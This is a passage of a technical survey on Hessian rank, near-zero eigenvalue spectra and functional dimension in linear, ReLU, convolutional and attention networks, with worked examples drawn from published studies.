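Testing an exact rank formula takes a lot of computation, because a slightly wrong threshold for counting singular values as nonzero changes the answer. Singh and colleagues computed full Hessians in 64-bit precision and found all their singular values. They used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, shrunk to 64 inputs to make this feasible, and tried several loss functions and ways of choosing the initial weights.

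For linear networks, the formula matched the measured rank exactly across different widths and depths. The number of training examples affected the rank only through r, so adding more images changed nothing once they spanned all the input directions. Rank also grew much more slowly than the number of weights. For a network with q = 10 and hidden layers of 5,000 units, the formula gives an increase in rank of only 99,900 when another such layer adds 25 million weights, or 0.4% of the number of weights added.

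The measured rank depends on the cutoff below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. Singh and colleagues trained a linear network with three hidden layers to copy a linear teacher, so an exact fit was possible. The Gauss–Newton rank stayed constant throughout training. The full Hessian's rank stayed at its initial value until the error had fallen to about 10⁻³⁰. Then the eigenvalues of the error-weighted term dropped below the cutoff one by one, leaving only the Gauss–Newton rank. Ordinary training stops long before that point, so counting every nonzero Hessian eigenvalue of a well-trained linear network will still give roughly the initial rank, while a higher cutoff can give the much smaller Gauss–Newton rank.

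The formulas apply during training only if the weight matrices keep their full rank. Singh and colleagues prove that the matrices do so under continuous-time gradient descent, assuming square matrices, suitably matched initial weights and centred data. They observed the same behaviour in experiments without these restrictions. The upper bounds hold even if a matrix loses rank.

### ReLU networks and biases

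With nonlinear activations, many eigenvalues that would be exactly zero in the linear network are tiny but nonzero, so a strict count gives a much higher rank. To test how much these small eigenvalues matter, Singh and colleagues took a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units and rebuilt its Hessian from only the top eigenvectors. When they kept as many eigenvectors as the rank predicted by the linear formula, the relative error was 0.002%. This is good evidence that the linear rank works as a numerical rank, which is what an optimizer that approximates the Hessian needs. It doesn't show that the discarded directions leave the function unchanged, because a direction with very low curvature can still alter the outputs.

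The proved result for ReLU networks is far weaker. For one hidden layer with M̃ active units, meaning units that switch on for at least some inputs, the Gauss–Newton rank is at most

M̃(r + K − 1)

The proof treats the network as a sum of M̃ networks with one hidden unit each. Each unit has r incoming and K outgoing weights that matter, but scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Each unit therefore adds at most r + K − 1 to the rank. The proof assumes that the examples that activate a unit span as many directions as the whole dataset, which is typically true at initialization when there are more than twice as many examples as input dimensions. At a minimum where the errors are zero, the same bound applies to the full Hessian.

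For a network with 784 independent inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs, the bound is 79,300 out of 79,400 weights. The linear formula gives a Gauss–Newton rank of 7,840, about a tenth of the bound. The proof does not establish where a useful count lies between the two.

For several hidden layers, Singh and colleagues report a similar bound as an empirical fact: the Gauss–Newton matrix has at least one zero eigenvalue per hidden unit, plus M₁(d − r) for input directions missing from the data. This bound can be derived without experiments. The units' rescaling directions account for the first part, and the second follows because changing the first layer's weights along a missing input direction doesn't affect the outputs either.

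Biases hardly change the Gauss–Newton count in a linear network. Singh and colleagues prove that biases raise the rank by at most K when the inputs have mean zero. In their experiments the increase was exactly K, even when the inputs did not have mean zero. This fits the earlier count, in which the hidden biases are redundant. Adding eight biases to the 2-3-3-2 network brings it to 29 parameters and raises its Gauss–Newton rank from 4 to 6. The empirical formula for the rank of the full Hessian at initialization gives 26, up from 20, so it again counts directions that add nothing to what the network can compute.

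### Convolutions and attention

A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across its input, so its matrix repeats the filter's weights in every row, shifted by one position each time. Singh, Hofmann and Schölkopf (2023), in *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this matrix form to extend the rank bounds to convolutional networks with linear activations. Their bounds are exact for one hidden layer and stayed close to the measured rank in deeper networks. As the number of channels (filters per layer) grows, the parameter count grows quadratically but the Hessian's rank grows only linearly, so the rank scales roughly as the square root of the parameter count. The fully connected result is the special case in which each filter covers the whole input. These are again ranks of the full Hessian at initialization, so a higher rank doesn't necessarily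 mean that the network can compute more functions.

Repeating weights also leaves fewer symmetries, because a matrix inserted between two layers has to preserve the repeated pattern. Kühn and Rosenow study a linear network with one filter that wraps around at the edges and an output that is a weighted sum over positions. They find exactly as many symmetry directions as the filter has weights. With a filter of length 3 and ten positions, the network has 13 weights, of which 3 are therefore redundant. That leaves 10, the number of coefficients in the end-to-end function.

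There is no comparable rank formula for transformers, but in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024) derived the exact Hessian for a single self-attention layer with squared error. The block for the value weights has the same Kronecker structure as a layer of a linear network. The blocks for the query and key weights are more complicated because the softmax makes them depend on how each token spreads its attention.

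The Gauss–Newton rank of an attention layer, unlike that of a linear network, depends on the attention pattern as well as on the widths. The query and key blocks of the Gauss–Newton matrix depend on the variance of the token vectors under each token's attention weights. If every token attends to exactly one token, this variance is zero and so are the blocks. A small change to the queries or keys then has no first-order effect on the output, although the layer has the same symmetries as before.

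The softmax also changes the error-weighted term. Ormaniec and colleagues show that without the softmax, this term has no entries that pair a weight matrix with itself, just as in a linear network. The softmax adds such entries for the query and key matrices, and they can make the curvature negative even when only one of these matrices changes.

Differences in scale also make numerical counts harder to interpret. In a one-block GPT-2 model at initialization, Ormaniec and colleagues found that the Hessian's entries for the query weights were about a hundred times smaller than those for the value weights. Removing the softmax made the two sets of entries similar in size. A single cutoff for the whole matrix could therefore discard many query directions that do affect the output.

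## In nonlinear networks, which near-zero eigenvalues come from symmetry and which from the data?

No general formula gives the Hessian's rank in a ReLU network, so the early evidence is experimental. In 2016, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed all the Hessian eigenvalues of some small networks and found that most were near zero and a few were much larger. Near-zero eigenvalues appeared even at random initial weights.

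*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) varied the data and the network separately. In one experiment, the data came from k Gaussian clusters, one per class, and the network had 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 ReLU units. For k = 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, exactly k eigenvalues lay above the visible gap. The experiments also supported an earlier conjecture that increasing the network's size only enlarges the bulk and changing the data only affects the outliers. Some small negative eigenvalues remained after training stopped making progress, so the trained networks were not quite at a minimum.

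If the bulk eigenvalues were all zero, a network with thousands of weights would have only a few effective parameters. An eigenvalue can be near zero because changing the weights along its eigenvector barely changes the function on any input, or because the change affects only inputs missing from the dataset. More data would raise the eigenvalue only in the second case.

### Too few examples

For a network with p parameters and one output, trained on n examples, the Gauss–Newton matrix has rank at most n, so at least p − n of its eigenvalues are zero. Sagun and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation of the bulk of eigenvalues near zero. The explanation carries over to the full Hessian near the end of training if the Hessian's other term, the network's second derivatives weighted by the errors, is small. They expect this when the errors are uncorrelated with those second derivatives.

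In *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Cooper (2018) proves a sharper result for networks with a smooth activation function and p > n parameters that can fit n scalar labels exactly. For almost every choice of labels, the exact fits form a smooth surface of dimension p − n. At every point on that surface, the Hessian has exactly n positive eigenvalues and p − n zero eigenvalues.

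The proof uses the Jacobian J of the map from the weights to the n predictions. By Sard's theorem, for all label vectors outside a set of volume zero, J has rank n at every exact fit. The Hessian equals JᵀJ at an exact fit, so it has rank n there too.

The model abx shows why the theorem needs "almost every". With a single example x = 1 and label 6, the exact fits form the hyperbola ab = 6, and the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue everywhere on it. If the label is 0 instead, the exact fits form two crossing lines, and the Hessian has no positive eigenvalue at the crossing point.

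We therefore usually can't learn anything about a network from the rank of its Hessian at an exact fit. If two smooth networks fit the same 1,000 examples exactly, both Hessians have 1,000 positive eigenvalues, even if one network has 10,000 weights and the other has 10 billion.

### A network with 220 weights

Consider a ReLU network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of 20 units, one output and no biases:

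f(x) = Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

The network has 200 incoming weights and 20 outgoing ones. The labels come from a network of the same shape, so an exact fit exists for any number of examples.

With 50 examples, at least 170 of the 220 eigenvalues are zero. The rescaling symmetry of the hidden units accounts for 20 of them, and the shortage of examples accounts for the other 150. With 1,000 examples, there are more examples than parameters, so no eigenvalues have to be zero for lack of data, but the 20 rescaling directions are still flat.

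To check that nothing else is flat, write the first-order change in the function as

Σ (vⱼ · x) 1[wⱼ · x > 0], where vⱼ = aⱼ δwⱼ + δaⱼ wⱼ

The bracket is 1 when unit j is active and 0 otherwise. The vectors vⱼ contain 20 × 10 = 200 numbers. Suppose no two units switch on at the same plane. If this sum is zero for every x, then vⱼ · x must be zero on the plane wⱼ · x = 0, because only term j can jump there. This means vⱼ = cⱼwⱼ for some number cⱼ, so the sum is Σ cⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x). Its slope jumps by cⱼwⱼ across the same plane, so cⱼ must be zero. The sum is therefore zero for every x only when all 200 numbers are zero, and the rank is 200 if the data are rich enough and no aⱼ is zero.

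For typical random inputs, the counts are:

| Examples | Gauss–Newton rank | Zeros from rescaling | Zeros from too few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 150 | 150 | 20 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 0 |

The same counts hold for the Hessian with noisy labels, provided training reaches a critical point where no example is exactly at a unit's switching point. In this network, the error-weighted term only pairs each aⱼ with its own wⱼ, and the entries are the sum of rₙxₙ over the examples that activate unit j. The gradient with respect to wⱼ is aⱼ times this sum. At a critical point with nonzero aⱼ, the sum is therefore zero, and so is the error-weighted term, even though the individual errors are nonzero.

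A direction can also be nearly flat because an input varies too little. Suppose the tenth input has a standard deviation of 0.0001 while the others have a standard deviation of 1. The curvatures for its 20 weights are then about 10⁻⁸ times the typical size. The exact rank is still 200, but counting only eigenvalues above 10⁻⁶ times the largest gives 180. If the tenth input is always zero, like the corner pixels in MNIST, the exact rank is also 180, and collecting more of the same data would not raise it.

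### Switching the nonlinearity on gradually

With plenty of varied data, the 220-weight network has only 20 eigenvalues that are exactly zero, so rescaling can't explain a near-zero bulk that contains most of the spectrum. Kühn and Rosenow propose that the bulk consists of directions that would be exactly flat if the network were linear, and that the ReLUs give them a little curvature.

They test this with the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive signals unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε. At ε = 0 the network is linear, and at ε = 1 it is an ordinary ReLU network. Their main example has 20 inputs, 20 hidden units, three outputs and 460 weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the student's weights equal the teacher's, so the fit is exact. The linear version has 20² = 400 zero eigenvalues and 60 positive ones.

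The leaky ReLU is a mixture of a linear function and an absolute value:

g(z) = (1 − ε/2) z + (ε/2) |z|

The network's output and its Jacobian split in the same way. Replacing x with −x flips the sign of the linear part of the Jacobian but not of the absolute-value part. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to be x or −x, so the products of the two parts average to zero, and the Hessian is

H(ε) = (1 − ε/2)² H_lin + (ε/2)² H_abs

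H_lin contributes no curvature along a flat direction of the linear network. The curvature there is ε²/4 times that of H_abs, so it grows as ε². Kühn and Rosenow show that bulk eigenvalues also start at order ε² in deeper networks and with other activations. To first order in the step size, moving along a symmetry direction can change the output only through the nonlinear part, which is proportional to ε. The Gauss–Newton matrix squares this change, which gives the order ε².

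In the two-layer network, nearly all the bulk eigenvalues scaled as ε² up to ε = 1, while the 20 eigenvalues from the rescaling symmetry stayed at zero.

In this experiment, the exact rank jumps from 60 at ε = 0 to 440 for any positive ε, however small, even though the eigenvalues change smoothly. At ε = 0.001, the network is linear for practical purposes, and counting only eigenvalues above 10⁻⁶ of the largest would still give about 60.

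In an ordinary ReLU network, ε is 1 and the formula gives H_lin and H_abs the same weight, ¼, so the ε² law doesn't explain why the bulk is low. The two matrices also have the same total curvature (the sum of their eigenvalues), because replacing z with |z| changes only signs in the Jacobian. But H_lin concentrates this total in 60 directions, while H_abs can spread it over as many as 440. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and three outputs, the corresponding numbers are 3,000 and about a million. Wide layers with few outputs should therefore have a particularly low bulk.

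### Do the bulk eigenvectors match the linear network's flat directions?

Similar numbers of small eigenvalues could be a coincidence, so Kühn and Rosenow also compare directions. For each eigenvector of the ReLU network's Hessian, they compute the share of its squared length that lies in the linear network's flat subspace. This overlap is 1 for a vector inside the subspace and 0 for a vector perpendicular to it. A random vector would have an overlap of 400/460 = 0.87 on average, so an overlap near 1 is weak evidence, much weaker than an overlap near 0.

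The bulk eigenvectors had overlaps near 1. The 60 leading eigenvectors that correspond to the linear network's curved directions had overlaps near 0.

The ReLU network also had three extra large eigenvalues, one per output. ReLU units never produce negative values, so the gradient of each output has a nonzero average over the inputs, which adds one large eigenvalue. In a simplified network with one output and very wide layers, Kühn and Rosenow calculate that the top eigenvector lies half inside the linear network's flat subspace. A flat direction of the linear network can therefore contribute to the sharpest direction of the ReLU network.

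The match was less close with a second hidden layer of 20 units. The leading overlaps levelled off near 0.2, compared with a random baseline of 0.93, and most bulk eigenvalues stopped following the ε² law before ε reached 1.

Their convolutional example, a larger version of the earlier linear wrap-around network, gives cleaner evidence. It has a filter of length 11 and 190 output weights (201 weights in total), and so has 11 symmetry directions. Without wrapping, the only exact symmetry left is the rescaling between filter and output weights. Even so, the eigenvectors of the 11 smallest eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the 11 directions of the wrapped network. A random vector would have an overlap of only 0.055, so this result is unlikely to be chance. However, it isn't evidence about ReLUs, because the edges break the symmetry here.

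### The CIFAR-10 network

The largest test uses the 410,880-weight CIFAR-10 network from earlier, which reached 53% test accuracy. For comparison, Kühn and Rosenow copy its weights into a network without ReLUs but with the same softmax. Because of the softmax shift, this linear network has only nine independent outputs.

Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. A large patch of sky can make half the image brighter, for example, while neighbouring pixels rarely differ sharply. The top 100 directions contain 90% of the variance. Kühn and Rosenow therefore whiten the images before training, which here means rescaling those 100 directions to equal variance and leaving the others much smaller. The linear network's weight directions then fall into three groups:

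| Effect of a small weight change on the linear network | Directions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, for any input | 383,232 | 93.3% |
| Changes the outputs only along low-variance input directions | 26,748 | 6.5% |
| Changes the outputs along the top 100 input directions | 900 | 0.2% |

Of the 383,232 architectural directions, 350,336 come from the narrow output. The later layers can transmit only nine of the first layer's 128 dimensions to the softmax, so first-layer changes in the other 119 have no effect. Matrices inserted between layers give another 32,768, and the softmax shift gives 128.

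In the actual ReLU network, nearly all of these directions are only approximately flat. They outnumber its 384 exact symmetry directions by about a thousand to one.

The two networks matched well. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 leading eigenvectors of the ReLU network had overlaps near 0 with the other two groups combined, and the overlaps rose towards 1 after the 900th. The random baseline is 0.998.

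The Hessian is too large to diagonalize, so Kühn and Rosenow computed only the top 5,000 eigenvectors. These contained 95% of the linear network's 900-dimensional curved subspace, leaving the equivalent of 45 dimensions spread across the other 405,880. On average, about 0.01% of each remaining eigenvector's squared length is in the curved subspace, compared with 0.2% for a random vector.

This is good evidence that the linear network predicts where the ReLU network's large curvatures are, but weaker evidence about the sources of the small ones. The overlap combines the 383,232 architectural directions with the 26,748 low-variance ones, so it doesn't show which group a given bulk eigenvector belongs to. The experiment also didn't measure the sizes of most bulk eigenvalues. Without whitening, the sharp change at 900 disappeared, and the top 5,000 eigenvectors contained 88% of the curved subspace.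 In ordinary image data, the effects of low variance and approximate symmetry are mixed.

### Zeros that more data doesn't remove

The CIFAR-10 network has enough training examples that their number does not force any eigenvalues to be zero. The training set has 50,000 images, and nine independent scores per image allow a rank of up to 450,000, more than the number of weights. Arjevani notes more generally that a large near-zero bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and even for the expected loss, which corresponds to infinite data. The bulk and outliers also appear in very small networks, where random-matrix theories built for large ones don't apply. The number of classes doesn't always explain the outliers either, since the number of outliers can grow with the number of inputs in a regression network with a single output.

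Part of Arjevani's explanation is that ReLU networks can have many exactly flat directions besides the rescalings. Consider a classifier for two Gaussian clusters centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units, two outputs and no biases, so it has 12 weights. At one family of optimal weights, the first hidden layer computes

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

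At most one of the first layer's outputs, z₁ and z₂, is positive for any input. The second layer computes ReLU(z₁ − αz₂) and ReLU(z₂ − βz₁), with α and β positive. When z₂ is positive, z₁ is zero, so the first unit outputs zero for any positive α. When z₂ is zero, so is αz₂. Small changes to α therefore never affect the output, and the same is true of β.

Four of this network's eight zero eigenvalues come from rescaling, two from the softmax shift, and two from α and β. The α and β directions lie outside the orbits of the usual symmetries, and Arjevani calls such directions transverse. More data would not remove these last two zeros, because moving along α or β does not change the network's output for any input.

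There can be many more transverse directions. Arjevani proves this for a ReLU network with h inputs, two hidden layers of h units and one output, when the second hidden layer's weights and biases are all positive. The first hidden layer's outputs are never negative, so the second layer's units are always on and that layer is linear. Only the product of its weights with the output weights affects the function. A change to the second layer's weights has no first-order effect if each column of the change is perpendicular to the output weights, which gives h(h − 1) flat directions.

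Counting biases and rescalings as well, the Gauss–Newton matrix has at least h(h + 2) zeros:

| Source | General count | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer weights, perpendicular to the output weights | h(h − 1) | 90 |
| Second-layer biases, perpendicular to the output weights | h − 1 | 9 |
| Second-layer biases offset by the output bias | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaling of hidden units | 2h | 20 |
| Total | h(h + 2) | 120 |

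With h = 10, at least 120 of the 231 eigenvalues are zero, and only 20 of these come from rescaling. The result holds for any data and any loss, at almost every weight setting that meets the sign condition. The full Hessian has at least h(h − 1) = 90 zeros, even away from critical points.

The sign condition is demanding. When h = 10, it requires 110 weights and biases to be positive, which would happen with probability 2⁻¹¹⁰ if each had a random sign. The condition is more natural for some learning problems. If the target is the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over the inputs, the first hidden layer can compute the individual ReLUs and the second can add them with positive weights. Arjevani shows that the Hessian of the expected loss has exactly h(h + 2) zero eigenvalues at a large family of such exact fits. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, removes the transverse zeros because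 a GELU unit is never exactly linear.

The same mechanism works in convolutional networks. Arjevani studies a simplified version of AlexNet, an early image classifier. It has one channel per convolutional layer and a 3 × 3 filter in the first layer, and its target is the sum of the pixels' ReLUs. When the network fits the target exactly and has positive weights in all the middle layers, only n + 8 eigenvalues are nonzero for an image of n pixels (792 for a 28 × 28 image), regardless of depth.

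The Hessian of a tiny attention model has zeros from several sources. Each prompt contains pairs of numbers in which the second is the first plus an unknown shift, and the model has to apply the same shift to a new number. The model's parameters are a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, each of length h. Arjevani finds that the Hessian has 3h − 3 zeros at an exact fit where the query and key vectors are both zero. The attention scores depend on the product of a query and a key, so neither vector has a first-order effect at that point, which accounts for 2h zeros. The tokens occupy only three dimensions, so the value vector's other h − 3 dimensions have no effect either. With h = 64, 128 zeros come from the special point in weight space and 61 from the data.

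### How a symmetry can group eigenvalues without making them zero

Most eigenvalues in the bulk of an ordinary network's spectrum are small but nonzero, so exact flat directions can't fully explain the bulk. Arjevani also uses symmetries of the Hessian itself, which are transformations that map each small weight change to one with the same curvature. These symmetries can exist even when no swap or rescaling of hidden units leaves the weights unchanged.

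In the two-cluster classifier, swapping the two input coordinates does not change the data distribution, so swapping the two columns of a change to the first-layer weights does not change the loss's curvature along it. This symmetry and others like it force the nonzero eigenvalues to occur in equal pairs.

With biases in the hidden layers but not in the output layer, the network has 16 parameters, and its eigenvalues are ten zeros and three pairs of equal values. Arjevani uses this network as a symmetric reference for the full network, whose two output biases break the symmetry. The full network has 18 parameters, and its eigenvalues are 12 zeros, one remaining pair and four separate values. The two largest come from the reference network's largest pair and are the two outliers that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun observed in 2016.

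The reference replaces the randomly placed centres of k clusters with the nearest perpendicular ones, which makes the clusters interchangeable. Arjevani analyses a bias-free network with k inputs, hidden layers of 2k units and k outputs, at an explicit set of optimal weights. With k = 15, the network has 1,800 weights and its Hessian has 960 zero eigenvalues. Only 29 of the other 840 eigenvalues belong to groups that stay away from zero as k grows. One group of outliers consists of 14 equal eigenvalues. Moving the centres back to their random positions gives these eigenvalues 14 different values, which helps explain why the number of outliers in the 2017 experiments increased with the number of classes.

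However, the symmetry only forces eigenvalues to be equal. Showing that so many are near zero takes a separate calculation, which finds that the curvature is at most 32/k for weight changes whose matrices have rows that sum to zero in suitable coordinates. These directions are only weakly aligned with the data. The small eigenvalues in this model therefore depend on both the data and the architecture, and can't be cleanly attributed to either one.

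Arjevani proves that a near-zero bulk of eigenvalues exists at random initial weights, without assuming any symmetry in the data. The theorem covers a two-class ReLU network with two hidden layers of h units and a standard random initialization. For example, a network with ten inputs of mean square 1 and h = 1,000 has 1,014,002 parameters, and the theorem implies that, with probability at least 90%, more than 93% of its eigenvalues are between 0 and 0.1. The proof bounds the total curvature along changes to the middle weight matrix. That total grows like h, while the number of directions grows like h², so the average falls like 1/h. The same spreading of curvature over many directions keeps the bulk low in the leaky-ReLU example.

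### How the two explanations compare

Kühn and Rosenow agree with Arjevani that the exact symmetries of ReLU weights usually account for a tiny part of the bulk, but they use the word "symmetry" differently. Kühn and Rosenow mean a change of weights that would leave a linear network's function the same, and they use it to predict which directions have low curvature. Arjevani usually means a transformation of the possible weight changes, and uses it to predict which eigenvalues are equal or nearly so.

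The two accounts coincide for a layer whose units are always on. Such a layer is linear, so the linear network's flat directions for that layer and the next are also exactly flat in the ReLU network. These include Arjevani's h(h − 1) transverse directions.

For an ordinary trained network, the linear comparison is probably the more useful guide, since it makes a specific prediction about directions that held in a test on real images. However, the match weakens with depth, and the comparison doesn't predict how small the eigenvalues will be. Arjevani's framework includes proofs for finite layer sizes and covers outliers and intermediate clusters as well as the bulk, but its exact results mostly concern synthetic data and specially constructed weights. On MNIST the symmetry was only approximate. The eigenvalues of the last layers formed narrow bands only when Arjevani measured lengths in weight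 space in a way that suited the symmetry. With ordinary lengths, the bands spread into looser clusters.

Neither account justifies discarding the whole bulk of near-zero eigenvalues when counting the independent ways a network can change its function. The 220-weight ReLU network has 200 such ways, but removing every direction that is flat in the linear version would leave only ten effective parameters, one for each input.

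### Separating the sources in practice

The Gauss–Newton matrix is the best starting point for finding the source of a particular network's small eigenvalues, because exact symmetries give it zero eigenvalues even if training stopped early.

The number of examples is the easiest thing to vary, since this only requires recomputing the matrix on larger and larger samples of inputs with the weights fixed. Retraining each time would change the weights and confuse the comparison. In the 220-weight network, the number of zero eigenvalues falls from 170 to 120 to 70 and then stops at 20, so 150 of the original zeros came from having too few examples and the remaining 20 have other causes.

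Whitening the inputs can show which eigenvalues are small because an input barely varies. Kühn and Rosenow retrained their network on whitened images, but one can also whiten the inputs with an invertible matrix V and multiply the first-layer weights by its inverse. This leaves the function and the exact rank unchanged but makes those eigenvalues larger. If an input never varies, V cannot change that, and one has to count the affected weights separately.

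The last step is to project onto known directions. This involves writing down the rescalings, softmax shifts and other symmetry directions, making them orthogonal, and checking that the Jacobian sends each one to zero. Removing them leaves the directions that these symmetries don't explain. For approximate symmetries, we can compute overlaps with the linear network's flat directions, keeping the architectural directions separate from the low-variance ones. Each overlap needs a random vector's overlap as a baseline.

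The expected outcomes are roughly these:

| Source of a small eigenvalue | With more examples | After whitening | Where its eigenvector lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Rises | Stays at zero | No special place |
| Low-variance input | Stays small | Rises | First-layer weights on that input |
| Exact symmetry | Stays at zero | Stays at zero | Computed symmetry directions |
| Symmetry broken by the ReLUs | Stays small | Usually stays small | Linear network's flat directions |
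| Always-on layer | Stays at zero | Stays at zero | That layer and the next |

The cutoff for treating an eigenvalue as zero is the most common source of error. Forming JᵀJ squares the Jacobian's singular values, so a real effect of relative size 10⁻⁸ becomes an eigenvalue of relative size 10⁻¹⁶, which is about the limit of 64-bit precision. Computing the singular values of J directly avoids this. Plotting the count against the cutoff also helps. A count that stays at 200 as the cutoff moves from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷ is more reliable than one that changes at every step.

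Automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute derivatives in software, misses some of the curvature of ReLU networks. Arjevani gives the example of averaging ReLU(x − w) over a standard normal x. The second derivative of this average with respect to w is the normal density at w, about 0.40 at w = 0. Automatic differentiation returns zero however many samples are used, because for each x the function is two straight pieces and the software ignores the corner between them. Finite differences can recover the missing curvature if the step is wide enough to cross many corners.

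Only the error-weighted part of the Hessian has this problem, because the Gauss–Newton matrix contains only first derivatives. The missing term is also zero at an exact fit. But at noncritical points or poor fits, the Hessian that software computes by averaging over samples can have zero eigenvalues that the Hessian of the expected loss doesn't have.

Some networks have no exact zero eigenvalues. Couto and colleagues observed that the Hessian always had full rank in their teacher–student networks with the error function, a smooth S-shaped activation. With polynomial activations, the rank was lower and worked as an effective parameter count. In the 220-weight architecture, if each unit squares its input, the network can only compute quadratic functions of ten variables, which have 55 coefficients, so there are at least 165 zeros on any dataset. With ReLUs and enough data there are 20. With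 the error function there are typically none, because flipping the signs of a unit's weights is a discrete symmetry and so creates no flat direction. Many of the 220 eigenvalues may still be tiny, but without a clear gap between them and the rest, any numerical rank below 220 depends on the chosen cutoff.

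## How many independent ways can a ReLU network change its function?

On 50 examples, the 220-weight ReLU network had a Jacobian of rank 50. With more data, the rank rose to 200 and then stopped rising. Grigsby and colleagues call the rank on one set of inputs the batch functional dimension. The functional dimension is the largest rank that any finite set of inputs can give, which is 200 here. The Jacobian has p columns, one per weight, so p well-chosen inputs are always enough to reach the functional dimension.

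The gradient of the loss on a dataset is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, so each gradient descent step lies in the span of those rows. The dimension of that span is the batch functional dimension.

ReLUs have no derivative at their switching points, so the definition leaves out inputs at which the outputs are not smooth functions of the weights. For some weight settings, this rules out every input. For example, with ReLU(wx + b) at w = b = 0, raising b changes the output but lowering b does not, whatever the input is. The functional dimension is undefined at such settings, which have zero volume in weight space.

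### A network with seven parameters

Grigsby and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. They also put a ReLU on the output, which most networks don't have:

f(x) = ReLU(v₁ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c)

They set w₁ = 2, b₁ = −5, w₂ = −1, b₂ = 4 and v₁ = v₂ = c = 1. Unit 1 is then active for x > 2.5 and unit 2 for x < 4. The output ReLU is active everywhere, so it has no effect. The graph has slope −1 below x = 2.5, slope 1 between 2.5 and 4, and slope 2 above 4.

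On the inputs 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, the Jacobian is:

| Input | w₁ | b₁ | v₁ | w₂ | b₂ | v₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The v₁ column is twice the w₁ column minus five times the b₁ column. The v₂ column is four times the b₂ column minus the w₂ column. Both relations come from the rescaling symmetry of the two hidden units, so they hold at every input. No set of inputs can therefore give a rank above 5. The five rows in the table are linearly independent, so the functional dimension is exactly 5.

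Leaving out x = 3 lowers the rank to 4. The missing direction raises c and lowers both hidden biases by the same amount. These changes cancel wherever exactly one hidden unit is on, so they affect the output only for inputs between 2.5 and 4, where both are on. Adding x = 1.5 or x = 7 would not restore the rank. On a straight piece of the graph, the derivatives change linearly with x, so inputs beyond the first two on each piece cannot raise the rank. With n input dimensions, n + 1 inputs per linear region are enough, provided they don't all lie in a common hyperplane. Grigsby and colleagues prove this for weights in general position whose arrangement of regions stays the same under small changes to the weights.

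The graph also gives the answer. Three slopes, the positions of two bends and a height describe it, but the middle slope is the sum of the outer two, so only five of these six numbers are independent.

Other weights in the same architecture give a much smaller functional dimension. For example, ReLU(−ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1) − 1) is zero up to x = 2 and has slope 1 beyond it. Nearby weights can only move the bend and change the slope, so the functional dimension is 2. Rescaling explains two of the five flat directions, and the other three exist because the output ReLU removes most of the hidden units' effects from the output.

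### The largest possible value

Grigsby and colleagues prove that the functional dimension is at most p minus the number of hidden units. Since each hidden unit has one bias, this bound equals the number of weights plus the number of output biases, which is 4 + 1 = 5 in the example.

The bound follows from the one rescaling direction per hidden unit. It holds even at exceptional weight settings where some of these directions vanish, because the rank of a continuously changing matrix cannot be higher at one point than at the points close to it. For the same reason, a small enough change to the weights can raise the functional dimension but never lower it.

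Every network whose layers get steadily narrower has some weight settings that reach the bound, but some architectures have none. A chain of 99 layers with one unit each has 198 parameters and 98 hidden units, so its bound is 100, but its largest functional dimension is 4. A ReLU applied to a linear function of one variable gives a graph with a flat part and a sloping part. Another layer can flip, stretch or clip this graph, but the result is always constant, a flat part joined to a slope, or a slope between two flat parts. However long the chain is, the most complicated of these shapes is described by four numbers, which are the positions of its two bends and the heights of its two flat parts.

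### One function, several dimensions

Two weight settings that compute the same function can have different functional dimensions. Grigsby and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x + 1), which the seven-parameter network can compute in several ways.

The function ReLU(x + 1) can be written as ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1) or as ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 2)), and the two networks have different functional dimensions. In the first, the two hidden units meet at x = 0, where their slopes match. Small weight changes can tilt and shift the line on each side of zero independently, so the functional dimension is 4. In the second, small weight changes affect the output, to first order, only by tilting and shifting the line to the right of −1, so the functional dimension is 2.

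In this second setting, the output ReLU is exactly at its switching point for inputs between −2 and −1, and the definition excludes those inputs. The difference in dimension doesn't depend on this, because ReLU(ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(−x − 3) − 1) also equals ReLU(x + 1), has no such interval, and has dimension 2 as well.

The set of all weights that compute a given function can also consist of separate pieces. For |x|, both bends must be at zero, so both hidden biases and the output bias are zero. One unit must handle positive inputs and the other negative inputs. Either v₁w₁ = 1 and v₂w₂ = −1, or the other way round, with both v₁ and v₂ positive. In each case, rescaling the two units traces out a two-dimensional surface. Swapping the units maps one surface to the other, but a continuous path between them would have to take w₁ through zero, where the network no longer computes |x|.

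Symmetries do not always connect weights that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(wx + b) is zero for every x at both (w, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1). Some weights arbitrarily close to (0, 0) give a positive output at x = 0, but no weights close to (0, −1) do. A continuous, reversible transformation of weight space that never changed the function computed would preserve this difference, so no such transformation can map one setting to the other.

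### Hidden symmetries

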